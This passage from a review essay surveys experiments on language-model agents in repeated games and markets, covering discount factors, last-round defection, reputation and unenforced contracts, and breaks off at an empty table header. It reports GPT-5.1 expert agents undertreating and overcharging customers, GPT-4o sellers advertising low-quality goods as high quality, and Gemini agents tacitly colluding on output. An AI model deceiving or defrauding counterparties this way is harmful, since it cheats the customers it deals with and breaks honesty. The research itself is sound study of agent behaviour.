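The scoring method could produce part of this fall. Tewolde and colleagues used a fixed number of rounds instead of ending games at random, and gave later rounds less weight, in line with δ, to reduce noise in their results. The first round therefore counts for about 30% of the score at δ = 0.7 but only about 10% at 0.9. If the models cooperate most at the start, when nobody has a record, a lower δ raises the score even if their behaviour is identical. For example, a group that cooperated 80% of the time in the first round and 30% afterwards would score 45% at δ = 0.7 and 35% at δ = 0.9, a gap nearly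 half the size of the observed drop. Comparing unweighted cooperation round by round would show how much of the drop comes from a change in behaviour.

### An agent with a built-in planner

Kang proves that if each agent learns to predict accurately how play will continue, and its plans become nearly the best response to those predictions, then play will almost certainly settle eventually close to an equilibrium of the rest of the game. Agents meet these conditions if each one guesses its partner's strategy, guessing likelier strategies more often, and plans the best response to that guess, provided that the partner's true strategy is among those it considers.

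Under the theorem, cooperation can be stable but isn't guaranteed, because two agents that defect forever are also in equilibrium. Kang's experiments with Qwen 3.5-27B illustrate this. Two copies of the model played at least 200 rounds, after which the game continued with a probability of 0.75. That is high enough for cooperation to be stable in the games whose thresholds are easy to work out. If one breach ended cooperation for good, the minimum δ would be 0.4 in Kang's prisoner's dilemma, 0.25 for a seller tempted to deliver poor quality, and 0.5 for someone who has to work in return for help.

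Kang had agents play five repeated games with a prompt that described a cooperative plan and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. In rounds 190 to 200, the model never followed the cooperative path in any game when it played without explicit reasoning or when it predicted the partner's next move and chose the best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, both versions had settled on mutual defection. When the model instead guessed the partner's whole strategy and a planning procedure compared complete plans against that guess, it followed the cooperative path at least 99.5% of the time. When the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy rewards, the model with the planning procedure followed the path 73% to 79% of the time, compared with at most 15% for the simpler methods.

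The planning procedure compared possible futures on the model's behalf, so its success shows what an owner could build around a model, not what the model does by itself. The experiments kept the chance of continuing constant, so they don't show whether even the improved agent would respond to a change in that chance.

### Calculation or a remembered rule?

A model that cooperates at δ = 0.9 and defects at δ = 0.25 may have weighed the value of later rounds against the gain from defecting now. Or it may have learned from textbooks that people cooperate in long games and defect in short ones. Either would produce Gemini's results. Gemini's explanations show signs of both, since the one that gave the wrong number of rounds also praised Tit for Tat's record in repeated games.

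Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorisation would not have helped the models much, because the matches ended at random, one opponent played at random, and no record of matches between these models had been published. This is a good argument against memorised sequences of moves, but the models could still have used a memorised rule of thumb, which needs only the stated chance of ending and works against any opponent.

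Other researchers disguised the game. Zheng and colleagues called the actions U, D, L and R and used Dal Bó's less familiar payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues removed the names of the games, labelled the actions with codes, and included the traveler's dilemma, which is much rarer in the literature. They suspect that the models did well in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is simple or appears often in training data. But anyone who knows the prisoner's dilemma can still recognise it from the order of the payoffs, and a language model probably can too.

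None of these studies held the chance of another round fixed while changing the threshold, which would be a better test. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation can last at δ = 0.6 because the threshold is 0.5. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2 instead of 1, it would be a weaker threat, and the threshold would rise to 2/3. A calculating agent that had cooperated in the first game would then have reason to defect in the second, while an agent following a rule based only on the chance of another round would act the same way in both.

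The difference would matter to the supplier's owner. When the relationship has a 25% chance of ending each month, another order is likely, so a model that follows the rule of thumb would deliver good quality, though the calculation favours cheating because the temptation is 40 and the future is worth only 28. The customer would be better off with the model that follows the rule. But the rule could also lead a model to cheat when honesty is more profitable. If the temptation were only 2, honest delivery would be worthwhile even with a 75% chance of losing the customer each month, because the future would still be worth about 3.

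## What do agents do when they know the last round has come?

In the last month of its twelve-month contract, the supplier can't invest in the relationship by delivering good quality. Cooperation in the last round of any game whose length the players know can't be an investment either. When researchers tell language models how long a game will last, some cooperate until the last round and then stop, some carry on as before, and some hardly cooperate at all.

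Patience has no effect on whether an agent helps in a known last round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a short proof for a game in which a donor can give up an amount c to help someone else. In the last round, helping earns the donor −c and refusing earns 0. The discount factor doesn't matter because there is no later payoff for it to multiply. A donor who refuses may therefore be perfectly patient, and one who helps either has a reason other than later rewards or has made a mistake.

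The last round of a longer game, like a one-round game, has no future, but it can be compared with the round before it. In rounds nine and ten of a ten-round game, an agent has the same partner, the same payoffs and almost the same history. The main difference is that round nine has another round after it, so a sudden drop in cooperation in round ten suggests that the agent had been cooperating to benefit from later rounds.

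People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length, according to Affonso (2026) in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round, whatever the payoffs, as long as defecting gives a higher payoff in a single round. But in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) pooled earlier experiments, added a new one, and found that the game's parameters significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start.

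### Three patterns in ten-round games

Affonso tested 25 models. The prompts gave the total number of rounds, the current round and all earlier moves, and labelled the options with neutral letters. The results below come from ten-round games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and several group games. All the models in the table except GPT-5 Nano played only against simple programs, such as Tit for Tat, Grim and one that always defects.

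| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
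| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated in about 57% of games in the tenth and last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in at least 54% of games in each of the first nine rounds, but in none of its 61 games in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in less than 3% of games in every round.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until the last round and then defected. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no other plan scores higher against Tit for Tat or Grim. Nine rounds of mutual cooperation earn 27 points and a final defection adds 5, for a total of 32, while cooperating to the end earns 30. The economist David Kreps and three co-authors showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that this kind of temporary cooperation can be rational when players are unsure of each other's options, motives or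 behaviour.

GPT-5 Nano makes the choices that full backward induction would produce, but a model that treated every round as a separate game would make the same ones. Its last-round behavior can't distinguish these explanations, because it already cooperates so little that a drop would barely show. A game with no fixed end would be more informative, since backward induction needs a known last round to start from. Against Tit for Tat or Grim, defecting in every round earns 14 points, less than half of what Gemini's plan earns.

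### Why cooperate when nothing follows?

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of its last-round games, and most of the variation between games probably came from its partners. Over all rounds, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a partner had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in 56.9% of last-round games if 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine. The decline from 100% would then be mostly retaliation against uncooperative programs. The figures don't suggest that the ending itself affected Opus 4.6's choices, since it cooperated in 40 of its 72 games in round nine and 41 in round ten.

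Affonso doesn't give separate last-round rates for partners who had just cooperated, which would be the best measure. The comparison with people is also rough because the human subjects played other people, many of whom were defecting by the end, while some of the programs that Claude faced cooperated in every round.

Affonso interprets Claude's last-round cooperation as a sign that these models value cooperation for itself, but says the experiment can't rule out that they don't apply backward induction. Defecting in the last round doesn't require backward induction, though. The prompt identifies the round as ten of ten, so a player only has to see that defecting against a cooperator scores 5 and cooperating scores 3. To cooperate by mistake, a model would have to overlook the round number or fail to see what it means.

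Older models did make mistakes of this kind. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), pairs of "fair" GPT agents mostly still cooperated in the last round. Some of their explanations warned that defecting might lead the other player to defect too, although both moved at the same time. (Two copies of one model may well choose alike, but neither can cause the other's choice.)

Claude may also be repaying partners who have treated it well. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected almost every time in single-round games, yet it cooperated in 32% of the last rounds of Affonso's experiment. A model that valued cooperation with any partner should have cooperated in the single-round games too. The two experiments used different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

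Economists face the same problem with people. *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Chakraborty, 2023) compares selfish reputation-building with theories that add altruism, a sense of duty, or a preference for outcomes that are best for the pair. The experiment varies how quickly later rewards shrink, because each theory predicts a different response. Researchers could use the same design with language models.

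In the models' written reasoning, Affonso found that Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. The Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation through round nine, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. This supports the view that Gemini cooperated for the sake of future gains.

The counts are less informative about Claude. Its explanations still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in the last round. We would expect this if Claude valued them, but a model that cooperated out of habit might use the same words. In a sample explanation from round seven, Opus 4.6 cooperates because this benefits both players "in the long run", which is an argument about the future.

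A better test would vary how many points a player gives up by cooperating. In Affonso's four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a cooperative partner in the last round gives up 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. If an agent weighs fairness against points, its cooperation should fall more between rounds nine and ten as that number rises, while an agent that has overlooked the ending should show no fall in any version.

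### An announcement that changed nothing

Some smaller models seem to identify what kind of game they are in but not to use the fact that it is about to end. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family in a four-player game. Each player gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so the giver loses 0.6 but the group as a whole gains.

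Teo told the models in one version that the game would last ten rounds, and in the other that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. An 80% chance is high enough to sustain full contributions, because the threshold is 50% if one breach ends cooperation for good. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens per round in the open-ended version, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its answers, even though that version would last only five rounds on average. The smaller models contributed about the same in both versions.

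Teo then added the sentence "This is the final round." The 32-billion-parameter model kept giving its usual amount at every randomness setting except one, and Teo treats that exception as noise. People in a comparable experiment reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round over ten rounds, while the Qwen models' average contributions rose slightly.

Teo concludes that the model retrieves a response for a type of game, such as "open-ended, so cooperate", rather than reasoning from its position in the game. The results fit that account, but announcing the final round was a weak test. The printed prompt describes a ten-round game but lists the results of only two rounds before announcing the last. A model that noticed the contradiction might reasonably have doubted the announcement. It would be worth repeating the test with nine rounds of history.

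To reconcile this result with Affonso's, Teo suggests that the ability to use backward induction may appear only in models larger than those in the experiment. This could explain why GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 3 models defected at the end, but not why Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its cooperation by almost half in the last round while the newer Sonnet 4.6 didn't cut it at all.

### Cooperation that fades before the end

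An agent that weighs the future might begin to defect before the last round, because a partner betrayed in round nine of ten can retaliate only once. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, observed early defection in agents based on Google's Gemini Pro.

Two agents each ran a firm and chose how much to produce. A firm's profit was its output multiplied by 15 minus the total output. If each firm responds selfishly to the other, both produce 5 and earn 25. If both hold back to 3.75, they earn about 28 each, though in a real market this would be collusion at the customers' expense. The agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by round five, although they couldn't communicate. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round nine, and an output of 5.25 followed in the last round, which is the best selfish reply to a partner producing 4.5. In their written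 reasoning, the agents counted the remaining rounds.

Yao and colleagues infer from each output how much weight an agent gives to its partner's profit, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as its own). They propose that this weight shrinks in proportion to the share of rounds remaining. But they measured weights of 1.0 in round five and 0.6 in round nine, where their formula allows at most 0.6 and 0.2. Cooperation lasted almost to the end and then collapsed within two rounds, much as Gemini 3 Pro's did in Affonso's games. These are illustrative runs from one family of models, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

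*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also reports a late collapse in three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, in ten-round games with three players. By the last rounds, the agents were mostly making the same uncooperative choices. When the prompts gave them cooperative personalities, some kept contributing late in the game while others defected.

### Lessons from three-round games

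If agents carry experience from one game to the next, defection can spread from the last round to earlier ones. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had agents play a series of short games before a longer one, using four open models, including Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. The short games were a three-round prisoner's dilemma with two players, another with four players, and a game with a shared pot. The final game also had a shared pot, but it lasted ten rounds and let players pay to punish each other. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson, which the researchers added to the agents' prompts. The models' weights didn't change, so the agents learned only through the text in their prompts.

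In the third round of the first game, one agent noted that its partner had cooperated twice and that no rounds remained, and it defected. The lesson written after that game was to either cooperate unconditionally or defect from the first round. After the four-player game, the lesson was that defecting from round one is the dominant strategy. At the start of the ten-round game, an agent cited these lessons as its reason to defect immediately. This resembles backward induction, except that defection moved to earlier rounds through written advice passed from one game to the next. The advice was bad for the final task, where cooperation had more time to produce gains and players could punish free riders.

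Agents that took the full course earned an average of 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by agents that took no course. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the lessons with neutral remarks such as "Consider your options carefully", the average rose to 251.1, so the content of the lessons caused the drop. Agents given neutral remarks also earned 19% more than agents that took no course, which suggests that even advice with no useful content affects play.

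Early defection can't account for the whole loss. Under the game's rules, players who all contribute nothing and punish nobody earn 200 tokens each over ten rounds, and any contribution raises the group's average. The agents averaged only 153.6, so they must have lost many tokens to punishment.

Last-round defection was common in every condition, including among agents with no lessons, so the course didn't create it. The course seems to have made agents defect earlier. *SODE* (2026), a study of social dynamics among agents, proposes measuring such a shift by recording the round in which each agent first defects and checking whether that round comes earlier as the agents play more matches. The agents never learn who their partners are and see only anonymous totals from earlier matches, which is meant to keep reputation from affecting the result.

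### An ending that nobody announced

A last round tests these ideas only if the players know about it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) withdrew a comparison from its first version for this reason. Seven models had played a prisoner's dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds, and the first version compared their cooperation with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. But the prompts gave only the current round number and never said when the game would end. As far as the models knew, many more rounds could follow round 15, so cooperating in it could have been a sensible investment.

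The audit also found defections that no model had chosen. Some models used up their limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. Empty answers made up 78% of the recorded moves of Moonshot's Kimi K2, which the first version had described as timing its defections strategically. With the empty answers included, cooperation among all the models seemed to decline to 76%, which could easily be mistaken for an endgame effect. Among real answers, cooperation was still about 90% in rounds 11 to 15.

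As described, Affonso's experiment avoids both problems. Every prompt stated the number of rounds, and Affonso excluded unreadable answers, which made up less than 1% of the total, instead of counting them as defections. The sharp drop in Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation is therefore unlikely to be a recording error. The same check matters when an agent deals with real customers, who may think it has decided to break its promise when it has run out of tokens and sent nothing.

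## Do agents protect their reputation when they buy and sell?

In the supplier's game, the customer discovers poor quality on delivery. Real buyers often learn less. A driver whose car runs again, for example, can't tell whether the mechanic replaced a part that still worked. Sellers can cheat such buyers and keep their business, so the prospect of future sales restrains sellers only if buyers notice bad service and react to it. When researchers put language models on both sides of a market, the buyers often failed to react, and in one such market nearly all the sellers cheated. Many models sold better goods when they could lose later sales because of buyers' public reviews.

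### An expert who decides what the customer needs

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, built a market for expert services with four experts and four customers, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each customer had either a big or a small problem, both equally likely, and only the expert could tell which. A full treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only small problems. The customer gained 10 if the problem was solved and nothing if it wasn't. A customer who stayed out of the market got 1.6.

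Each expert posts one price for the cheap treatment and another for the full one. A customer who chooses an expert must accept the treatment and pay whichever price the expert charges. The expert can therefore undertreat (give the cheap treatment for a big problem), overtreat, or overcharge (give the cheap treatment and bill for the full one). Undertreatment is closest to the supplier's temptation, because it saves the expert 4 and the customer finds out that the problem remains. Overcharging is harder to detect, since a customer whose problem is solved can't tell which treatment they received.

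In markets that lasted one round, experts with no special instructions about their goals asked about 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the full one. At those prices, honest service would have left the customer with 3.5 on average, more than twice the value of staying away. But the experts always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge 8, so the customer would have lost 3 on average, and almost no customers came.

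In the repeated version, the same eight agents met for 16 rounds and knew in advance how many rounds there would be. In some markets the experts had fixed names, so customers could remember who had treated them badly, while in others the names changed every round. Prices fell and most customers started to buy, but the experts hardly became more honest. The table compares the agents with human subjects in an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

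| | People, changing names | People, fixed names | GPT-5.1, changing names | GPT-5.1, fixed names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who bought | 73% | 85% | 77% | 88% |
| Undertreatment | 73% | 64% | 99.8% | 87% |
| Overcharging | 79% | 62% | 62% | 100% |
| Average price paid | 5.35 | 5.80 | 4.66 | 4.63 |
| Customers per active expert | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Fixed names reduced undertreatment by 13 percentage points among the GPT-5.1 experts and by 9 points among people, but the GPT-5.1 experts still undertreated far more than people did. The evidence on overcharging is contradictory. The GPT-5.1 experts overcharged more when they had fixed names, and an expert that cared only about its reputation might well cut back only on the fraud that customers notice. But Erlei and Meub also recorded what each expert planned to do with every customer, including those who went elsewhere, and fixed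 names slightly reduced overcharging in those plans.

At first, experts with fixed names planned to undertreat less often than the others, but this difference shrank by about half a percentage point per round. This could be because experts with fixed names were protecting their reputations, which are worth less when fewer rounds remain, or because they gradually learned that customers came back anyway.

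AI experts told to maximise their own payoff undertreated every customer with a big problem, whether or not the experts had fixed names. Telling experts instead to care only about fairness brought undertreatment below 5%. Among experts given neither instruction, undertreatment stayed above 99% even when a rule required them to charge for the treatment they actually gave. Among people under that rule, the rate was 53% with changing names and 36% with fixed ones.

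### Why customers kept paying

Everyone knew when the market would close, so backward induction predicts that selfish experts will cheat from the first round, however patient they are. The fraud therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.1 is impatient. The customers' behaviour is harder to justify. A customer who always expects the cheap treatment has an even chance of a solution worth 10, so it should pay at most 3.4 and stay out of the market if the price is higher.

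With self-interested experts and fixed names, customers paid about 4.1 on average. They bought 78% of the time, although together they earned $55 over the 16 rounds and could have earned $102 by staying away. They seem to have judged offers mainly by price. In one set of single-round markets, experts had to charge for the treatment they gave, and they asked about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the full one. They would earn 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the full one, so customers could have seen from the posted prices that undertreatment was more profitable. Every customer came anyway, and the experts planned widespread fraud.

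Customers had few ways to punish an expert. All four experts were copies of the same model with the same instructions, so a customer who left an expert that cheated would probably have found another that did the same. Staying away would have deterred fraud only if enough customers had done it to make fraud unprofitable.

Price competition also left the experts with little future profit to protect. With fixed names, the uninstructed experts that attracted customers posted average prices of about 2.3 and 4.7. At those prices, an honest expert would have earned 0.3 on each small problem and lost 1.3 on each big one, an average loss of about 0.5 per visit. In the supplier's formula, the profit from continued honesty would be negative, so no discount factor could make honesty worthwhile. To profit from honesty, an expert would have had to charge more and convince customers that the higher price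 bought better treatment.

Erlei and Meub report that fixed names raised customers' total income from $103 to $184 with uninstructed experts but lowered it from $160 to $55 with self-interested ones. Differences in the share of small problems probably explain most of this reversal. When nearly every expert undertreats, customers get a solution only if their problem is small. The reported prices and incomes imply that, with uninstructed experts, small problems made up about 63% of visits with changing names and 73% with fixed ones. With self-interested experts, the shares were about 69% and 48%. The design makes big and small problems equally likely, so these incomes are a poor guide to the effect of reputation. The undertreatment rates are more reliable because they are based only on big problems.

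### Lying when it always pays

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) set up an online marketplace with ten sellers and ten buyers, all based on GPT-4o. Sellers chose the quality of their goods and what quality to advertise, while the marketplace fixed the prices. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then gave a public thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

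| What the seller delivers | What the seller advertises | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality | Low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality | High quality | $6 | −$4 |

A seller had $18 to spend on production each round. It could make four high-quality units and earn $16 honestly, or make nine low-quality units, advertise them as high quality and earn $54. Bad ratings would normally make deception risky, but buyers in this market had enough money to buy every unit on offer and did so, so bad ratings did not reduce the seller's profit. Lei and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising seller should deceive buyers about every unit in all ten rounds.

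The GPT-4o sellers did this far less often. In one set of runs, 26% of the units they listed were fakes, meaning low-quality goods advertised as high quality. In another, fakes made up 46 of 357 sales, or 13%. The sellers in the second set together earned about $1,234 per run, less than a quarter of the $5,400 they would have earned by always deceiving buyers.

This restraint doesn't show that GPT-4o values honesty for its own sake. The prompt told sellers that a higher rating might attract more buyers and that some goods might not sell. A seller who believed this had a reason to protect its rating, even though ratings had no effect on sales. The 100% benchmark assumes sellers know that ratings don't affect sales. They could have worked this out from their sales records, but they had only ten rounds to do so.

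The buyers had some reason to buy everything. In the second set of runs, about 17% of the goods that sellers advertised as high quality were fakes, so buying a good advertised this way still gained the buyer $2.60 on average. A buyer with money to spare should refuse only a seller who is likely to cheat more than half the time. Reputation might matter more if buyers had less money and had to choose between sellers.

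During the market, Lei and colleagues also asked each seller whether it would switch to low quality if this were the final round and its reputation were about to disappear. Every seller said yes every time, but in the second set of runs the sellers produced an average of at least 13 high-quality units in every round, including the last. They were more honest than their answers suggested, unlike the present-biased supplier described earlier, which plans to be more honest than it turns out to be. The question may have encouraged them to say yes, since it mentioned maximising final profit.

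In another test, sellers read a notice that an $8,400 loan payment was due in seven days and the account held only $2,100. There were about 10 fakes per run, compared with 46 without the notice, even though a real business in that position might sacrifice its reputation for cash. But the sellers in this test could also message each other, which those in the comparison group couldn't, so either change may have caused the drop.

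A more direct remedy let sellers back their claims with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged a false claim. Fakes fell from 46 to 14 per run.

### Do good payers prosper because they plan ahead?

*When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes Diagon, a simulated labour market that gives agents more ways to build a relationship. Its 25 agents have different skills and use models from five families, including DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini. Each agent receives two tasks a round and must hire others to do them. Agents bid for the work, and the agent offering the task picks a winner, inspects the result and pays between 50% and 100% of the agreed price. The payment decision goes on both parties' records, so an agent that withholds half the price gains now but may put off good bidders later.

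Two results suggest that relationships matter in this market. Hiring was mutual far more often than the 8% that Liu and colleagues give as the random baseline. Agents with better payment histories also tended to end up richer (correlation of 0.44).

The first result is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems. It counts pairs of agents that have hired each other, which isn't the same as one agent returning repeatedly to a supplier it trusts. Differences in skill could also produce such pairs. If one agent is good at coding and another at finance, each may be the best bidder for the other's tasks every time, and they will keep trading even if neither thinks about the next round.

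Reputation and wealth could be linked even if agents don't plan ahead. A contractor that does good work is more likely to be paid in full, which improves both its record and its bank balance. Ability could therefore explain both. The correlation also leaves about four-fifths of the variation in wealth unexplained.

The market might also favour trustworthy agents even if none of them plans to be trustworthy. When hiring, agents can see each other's records and avoid those with bad ones. Replacement could also play a part, because every six rounds the poorest agent leaves and a copy of the richest joins, with the same model and skills but not the same record. In a 24-round run this replaces at most four of the 25 agents, so it can't explain much of the pattern. When Liu and colleagues replaced three agents every three rounds, every outcome they tested got worse. If replacement had been making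 agents more reliable, more of it should have helped, although it also brought in more newcomers with no record.

The records were noisy. About 42% of transactions ended in a dispute, and the rate didn't decline over time. Agents could tell excellent work from obvious failure, but among tasks with quality scores below 0.5, payment was only weakly correlated with quality (0.16). A contractor that improved its work from poor to mediocre could expect little extra money or reputation.

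Liu and colleagues could test for foresight by hiding the payment records in some runs, or announcing the last round, and seeing whether agents then kept more of the fee. If the agents paid just as much, the value of future business probably wasn't why they paid.

### Strangers who write about each other

The experiments in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* directly change how much future payoffs are worth. They use the donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 so that someone else receives 5. Nine agents take turns as donor and recipient, and no two meet more than once, so a recipient can never repay its donor. In one version, the recipient posts a public message about what the donor did, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The donor's later partners can read it before deciding whether to help.

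Without messages, a selfish donor has no reason to give. With them, a donor that gives 1 now can protect its chance of receiving 5 on its next turn as a recipient. Giving is then worthwhile if 5δ is at least 1, which means δ must be at least 0.2. The researchers set δ in the prompt at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. They also ran a version in which the agents knew the game would end after 36 rounds. The open-ended games also stopped then, but the agents didn't know they would. The table gives the percentage of turns on which donors gave.

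| Model | No messages, δ = 0.99 | Messages, δ = 0.1 | Messages, δ = 0.5 | Messages, δ = 0.99 | Messages, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 1 | 97 | 98 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 4 | 36 | 69 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 52 | 65 | 73 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0 | 27 | 90 | 94 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 24 | 1 | 94 | 54 |
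| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 50 | 62 | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning and OpenAI's o4-mini behaved almost as the theory predicts. They gave often when a good reputation could benefit them later, and almost never when there were no messages, the discount factor was below the threshold, or the end was known. This is stronger evidence than Gemini 2.5 Flash's response to the chance of a match ending, because three separate changes to the value of a reputation all had the expected effect. GPT-4o mini almost always gave when there were messages, even when giving wasn't in its interest.

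In its written reasoning, DeepSeek also correctly estimated that continued cooperation was worth about 2 at δ = 0.5. A donor that alternates between giving 1 and receiving 5 gets −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5 from each pair of turns. Each later pair counts for a quarter as much as the one before, so the total is 1.5/(1 − 0.25) = 2. A model following a rule such as "give if the future matters" would not need to calculate this value.

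However, the prompts told the agents to maximise their discounted reward, stated the discount factor and warned that messages might affect how others treated them later. In the main experiments, the prompts also explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Removing that explanation made no difference to DeepSeek with reasoning, which still gave every time at δ = 0.99. The results therefore show that some models can act on a stated discount factor, but they don't show which one the models would use if the prompt didn't state it.

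The same researchers built a market with six sellers and six buyers. High quality costs the seller 1 more to produce, and buyers can choose an expensive customised product, a cheap standard one or nothing. A seller that cheats on a customised order gains 1, but if its reviews then lead buyers to choose the standard product, it earns 1 less in every later round than it would from honest customised sales. With δ at 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.5, a seller gains much more by protecting its reputation than by cheating.

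Reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% for DeepSeek with reasoning, from 20% to 67% for Qwen3-235B and from 0% to 80% for Llama 4 Maverick. The share hardly changed for o4-mini, which already made high-quality goods 82% of the time without reviews. But higher quality didn't always raise sellers' profits. With Kimi K2, the share of high-quality goods rose from 26% to 99%, but sellers' average profit per round fell from 1.05 to 0.76. High quality cost sellers more, and buyers chose the customised product only 38% of the time, too rarely to make up for it.

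Unlike GPT-5.1's experts, these sellers had public reviews, a market with no announced end, and fixed prices that left a profit on honest customised sales. The two markets may therefore differ in honesty because of their rules rather than the models, and running the same model in both would help to show which.

GPT-4o mini's donations were a poor guide to how it would act as a seller. At a discount factor of δ = 0.99, it gave 99% of the time as a donor who could expect a public message, but made high-quality goods only 13% of the time as a seller facing public reviews.

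## Do agents keep agreements that nobody enforces?

Public reviews let strangers punish a seller that cheats, but only the value of dealing with each other again keeps the two parties to a relational contract from breaking it. People can sustain such agreements in the laboratory. Language model agents often break theirs when they benefit from doing so, but most of the experiments on these agents gave them little or no later benefit from keeping their agreements.

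### Trading partners in the laboratory

The human benchmark is an experiment in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004). Seven firms and ten workers traded for 15 periods. A firm offered a wage and asked for a level of effort from 1 to 10, but in two of the three versions of the market the worker could take the wage and ignore the request. Each unit of effort was worth 10 to the firm, while the worker's cost rose from 0 at level 1 to 18 at level 10. The pair therefore gained 82 in total from full effort and 10 from minimum effort, but in any single period the worker earned most by choosing the minimum.

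Firms could make offers to everyone or privately to one worker. Effort averaged roughly 7 when people kept the same identity, and roughly 3 when identities changed every period so that nobody could recognise an earlier partner. With fixed identities, most trades began with private offers, and firms shared the gains about equally with workers who performed well and dropped those who didn't. In the third version, where the experimenters enforced the agreed effort, people mostly made one-off trades and cared little whom they traded with.

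High pay mattered because it gave workers a reason to keep their jobs. A worker who gave full effort and received half of the surplus of 82 kept 41 after costs. Shirking would add 18 once, but a worker whom no firm hired received only 5 a period, so losing the job could cost 36 in every later period. Losing even one period of work would outweigh the gain from shirking. A worker whose wage barely covered the cost of effort would have had nothing to lose by shirking.

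Each experiment with language models leaves out part of this market. The simulated labour market Diagon comes closest, since its agents choose whom to hire and how much of the agreed price to pay, but it has no version with anonymous agents. The other studies fix the partners in advance, so agents can't drop a partner who breaks an agreement, which was the main punishment that Brown, Falk and Fehr's firms used.

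### A catering contract without a court

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had models negotiate and carry out an eleven-week catering contract. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers food in the five even-numbered weeks, so the first payment comes before any delivery and the last comes after all of them. Nobody enforces the contract, there are no refunds, and the parties can't communicate after signing. The prompts told customers to maximise the value of their food and remaining money, and caterers to maximise profit.

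The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When costs were predictable, the contracts were fairly efficient. But only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average in the hardest environment, where ingredient prices varied, stock spoiled, and up to half of an order could fail to arrive. A simple program that starts with high demands and gradually lowers them did better.

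None of the contracts included terms for what should happen after a shortfall, although the models could have added them. The businessmen Macaulay studied also left gaps in their contracts, but they could telephone each other when something went wrong. The agents could not, so they needed written terms more.

Sajja and colleagues measured how well models keep contracts by giving each model 180 ready-made contracts and a programmed partner. The partner honours each contract until the model breaks it, then stops paying or delivering. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first, and its average result. A customer's result is what remains of its $200 budget plus the value of the food it received.

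| Agent | Customer broke first | Supplier broke first | Customer's result | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
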